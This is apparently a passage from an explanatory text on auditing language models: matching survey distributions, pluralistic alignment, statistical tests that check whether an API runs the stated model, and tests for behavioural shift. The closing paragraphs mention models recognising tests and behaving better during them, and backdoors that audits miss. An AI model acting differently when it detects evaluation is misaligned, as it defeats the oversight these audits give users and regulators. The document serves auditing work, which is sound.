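| Variance of answers | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| City and county difference | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Black and White difference | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Full-time worker and unemployed difference | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Conservative and liberal difference | 0.03 | 0.35 |

The model ranked differences between city and county residents almost as well as a second group of respondents did. It did badly on differences between conservatives and liberals, but these were so small that even the two halves of the survey agreed poorly on them. The survey measured variance reliably, so the low score for variance reflects a failure of the model. The simulated answers also varied too little, with an average variance of 0.06 compared with 0.10 for real people.

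Ranking well is a weaker result than matching the distribution. The model's average answers were typically within 0.06 of the real averages on a scale from 0 to 1, but some were much further off. For example, it predicted that 64% of residents had opened their windows in the past day, when only 37.5% had.

A model can still recognise a survey despite advance registration. A multiple-choice question with standard wording looks like a survey item, and the model might answer it differently than it would if a user raised the same subject in conversation. An auditor could reword the question, but people's answers also depend on the wording, so the published results would no longer be a suitable reference and the auditor would need a new survey.

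### When a model should not match the public

Matching a population is a sensible goal for a model that stands in for survey respondents, but not for every model. If 20% of people believe a false medical claim, an assistant that matched the population would repeat the claim to one user in five. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) warns that copying a population's beliefs may also amplify its biases.

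*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes three ways for a model to reflect human disagreement: matching the distribution of views in a population, presenting the range of reasonable views, and answering faithfully from a particular perspective when a user asks for it. An assistant that described both sides of a dispute in every reply could do well at presenting reasonable views and still be far from any survey distribution. That distance is a fault only if the model is meant to reproduce people's answers.

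### Checking which model a service runs

Many customers use language models through an API, which lets their software send prompts to a company's computers and receive replies, but they cannot see which model produced a reply. To save money, a provider might quantise the model, which means storing its parameters with fewer digits, or run a cheaper model instead. If the developer has published the original model, an auditor can run a copy and use its output distribution as the reference.

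Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, did this with a test based on maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Their kernel counts the positions at which two replies to the same prompt have the same token. For one prompt, the squared MMD is then

MMD² = Σᵢ Σᵥ (Pᵢ(v) − Qᵢ(v))²,

where Pᵢ(v) is the probability that the reference copy has token v at position i, and Qᵢ(v) is the same probability for the service. The result is averaged over the prompts.

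This formula compares each position separately, so it can miss wrong combinations across positions, just as separate histograms of a molecule's angles can miss wrong combinations of angles. Gao and colleagues chose the kernel because it works well with few samples. Kernels that can detect every difference given enough data often detected none in small samples, where two long replies are almost never identical.

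They tested the method on modified copies of five models, using 25 Wikipedia passages as prompts and sampling ten continuations of each passage from the reference model and ten from the modified copy. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the median power was 77.4%. The test was weaker when it compared characters instead of tokens, which is necessary for services that return only text. For Llama 3.1 8B, it always detected a switch to GPT-4o-mini and detected a switch to Llama 3.1 70B 75% of the time. It detected a version with 8-bit parameters only 7% of the time, barely above the false-alarm rate, so passing the test is weak evidence that a model has not been mildly quantised.

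In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues used the test on 31 commercial versions of four Llama models from nine providers. They compared each version with Meta's published model at two common levels of precision, and counted it as different only if it differed from both. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven versions differed: all four from Perplexity, three from Amazon, two from Groq, and one each from Fireworks and Replicate. All four from Together AI passed. Liang co-founded that company, but the researchers did not share their work with any provider before publication.

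### Identity and correctness

This kind of audit establishes whether a service runs the stated model, but not whether that model is good. The reference is independent of the provider but not of the model, so it has every fault the model learned in training. If the original slow-clock model were the reference, an exact copy would pass and a corrected version would fail.

The size of the difference is also a poor guide to quality. On a set of programming problems, the MMD accounted for only about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap between versions. Some pairs of versions had a large MMD even though both solved fewer than 10% of the problems, because they gave different wrong answers.

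It makes little difference whether the model was trained on the prompts, since the genuine copy was trained on them too. The greater risk is that the provider recognises the audit and runs the genuine model only for requests that look like part of it. Sending the same 25 prompts ten times each is an unusual pattern that a provider could notice. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) introduces a test that sends each prompt only once and works with ordinary questions. Like a rank histogram for weather forecasts, the test checks whether ranks are spread evenly.

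A provider could also use the cheaper model for only some requests, which *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls dilution. If the cheaper model handles a fraction ε of requests, the squared MMD is ε² times its value for a full replacement. At 10% dilution, the squared MMD is 1% as large, and an auditor needs roughly a hundred times as many samples to detect the substitution.

Developers of closed models do not release the weights, so the reference must also come from an API. *KBF* (2026), which identifies models by the limits of their knowledge, records its reference through a single fixed provider. If that provider were not running the stated model, the reference would be wrong.

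### Testing for a change in behaviour

An exact identity test can be too strict for a developer who updates a model regularly and wants to know whether its behaviour has changed. Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, compare the two versions on a chosen behaviour and allow a tolerance. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in the first version of the paper, give the example of a regulator who certifies a model, hears that it may have changed, and poses as a customer to test it again. The test works as follows:

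1. Send the same prompt to the certified model and the current one.
2. Score both replies from 0 to 1, for example with software that rates toxicity. Call the scores b and b′.
3. Start with a stake of 1 and multiply it by (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′))/e^ε. Here φ is a small neural network that has learned from earlier prompts which scores are typical of each model, and ε is the tolerance.
4. Conclude that the behaviour has changed if the stake reaches 20. Otherwise retrain φ with the new scores and continue with another prompt.

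If the change is within the tolerance, the stake does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore check the result after every prompt without raising the false-alarm rate above 5%. If the two models differed enough to multiply the stake by 1.1 after each prompt with no tolerance, the test would end after 32 prompts, or after 67 with a tolerance of 0.05.

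Richter and colleagues retrained three models to remove their safety training and saved ten altered versions of each. With up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the least altered versions of Llama 3 8B almost 80% of the time. When they compared each original model with itself, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

The researchers set the tolerance by measuring changes that a user might consider harmless. For translation, they used the difference made by adding a few examples to Llama 3's prompt. They then compared Llama 3 with Aya 23, a model that specialises in many languages, and the test detected a difference in nearly every run after only 100 prompts. The difference was an improvement, as Aya's average translation score was 0.297, compared with 0.168 for Llama 3.

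The test can detect only changes that affect the chosen score. Richter and colleagues note that it is not designed to detect a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a rare trigger. It would also miss a model that recognises tests and behaves better during them, if the certified version did the same. Both sets of replies would reflect only test behaviour, so they could match even if the model behaved badly with ordinary users.
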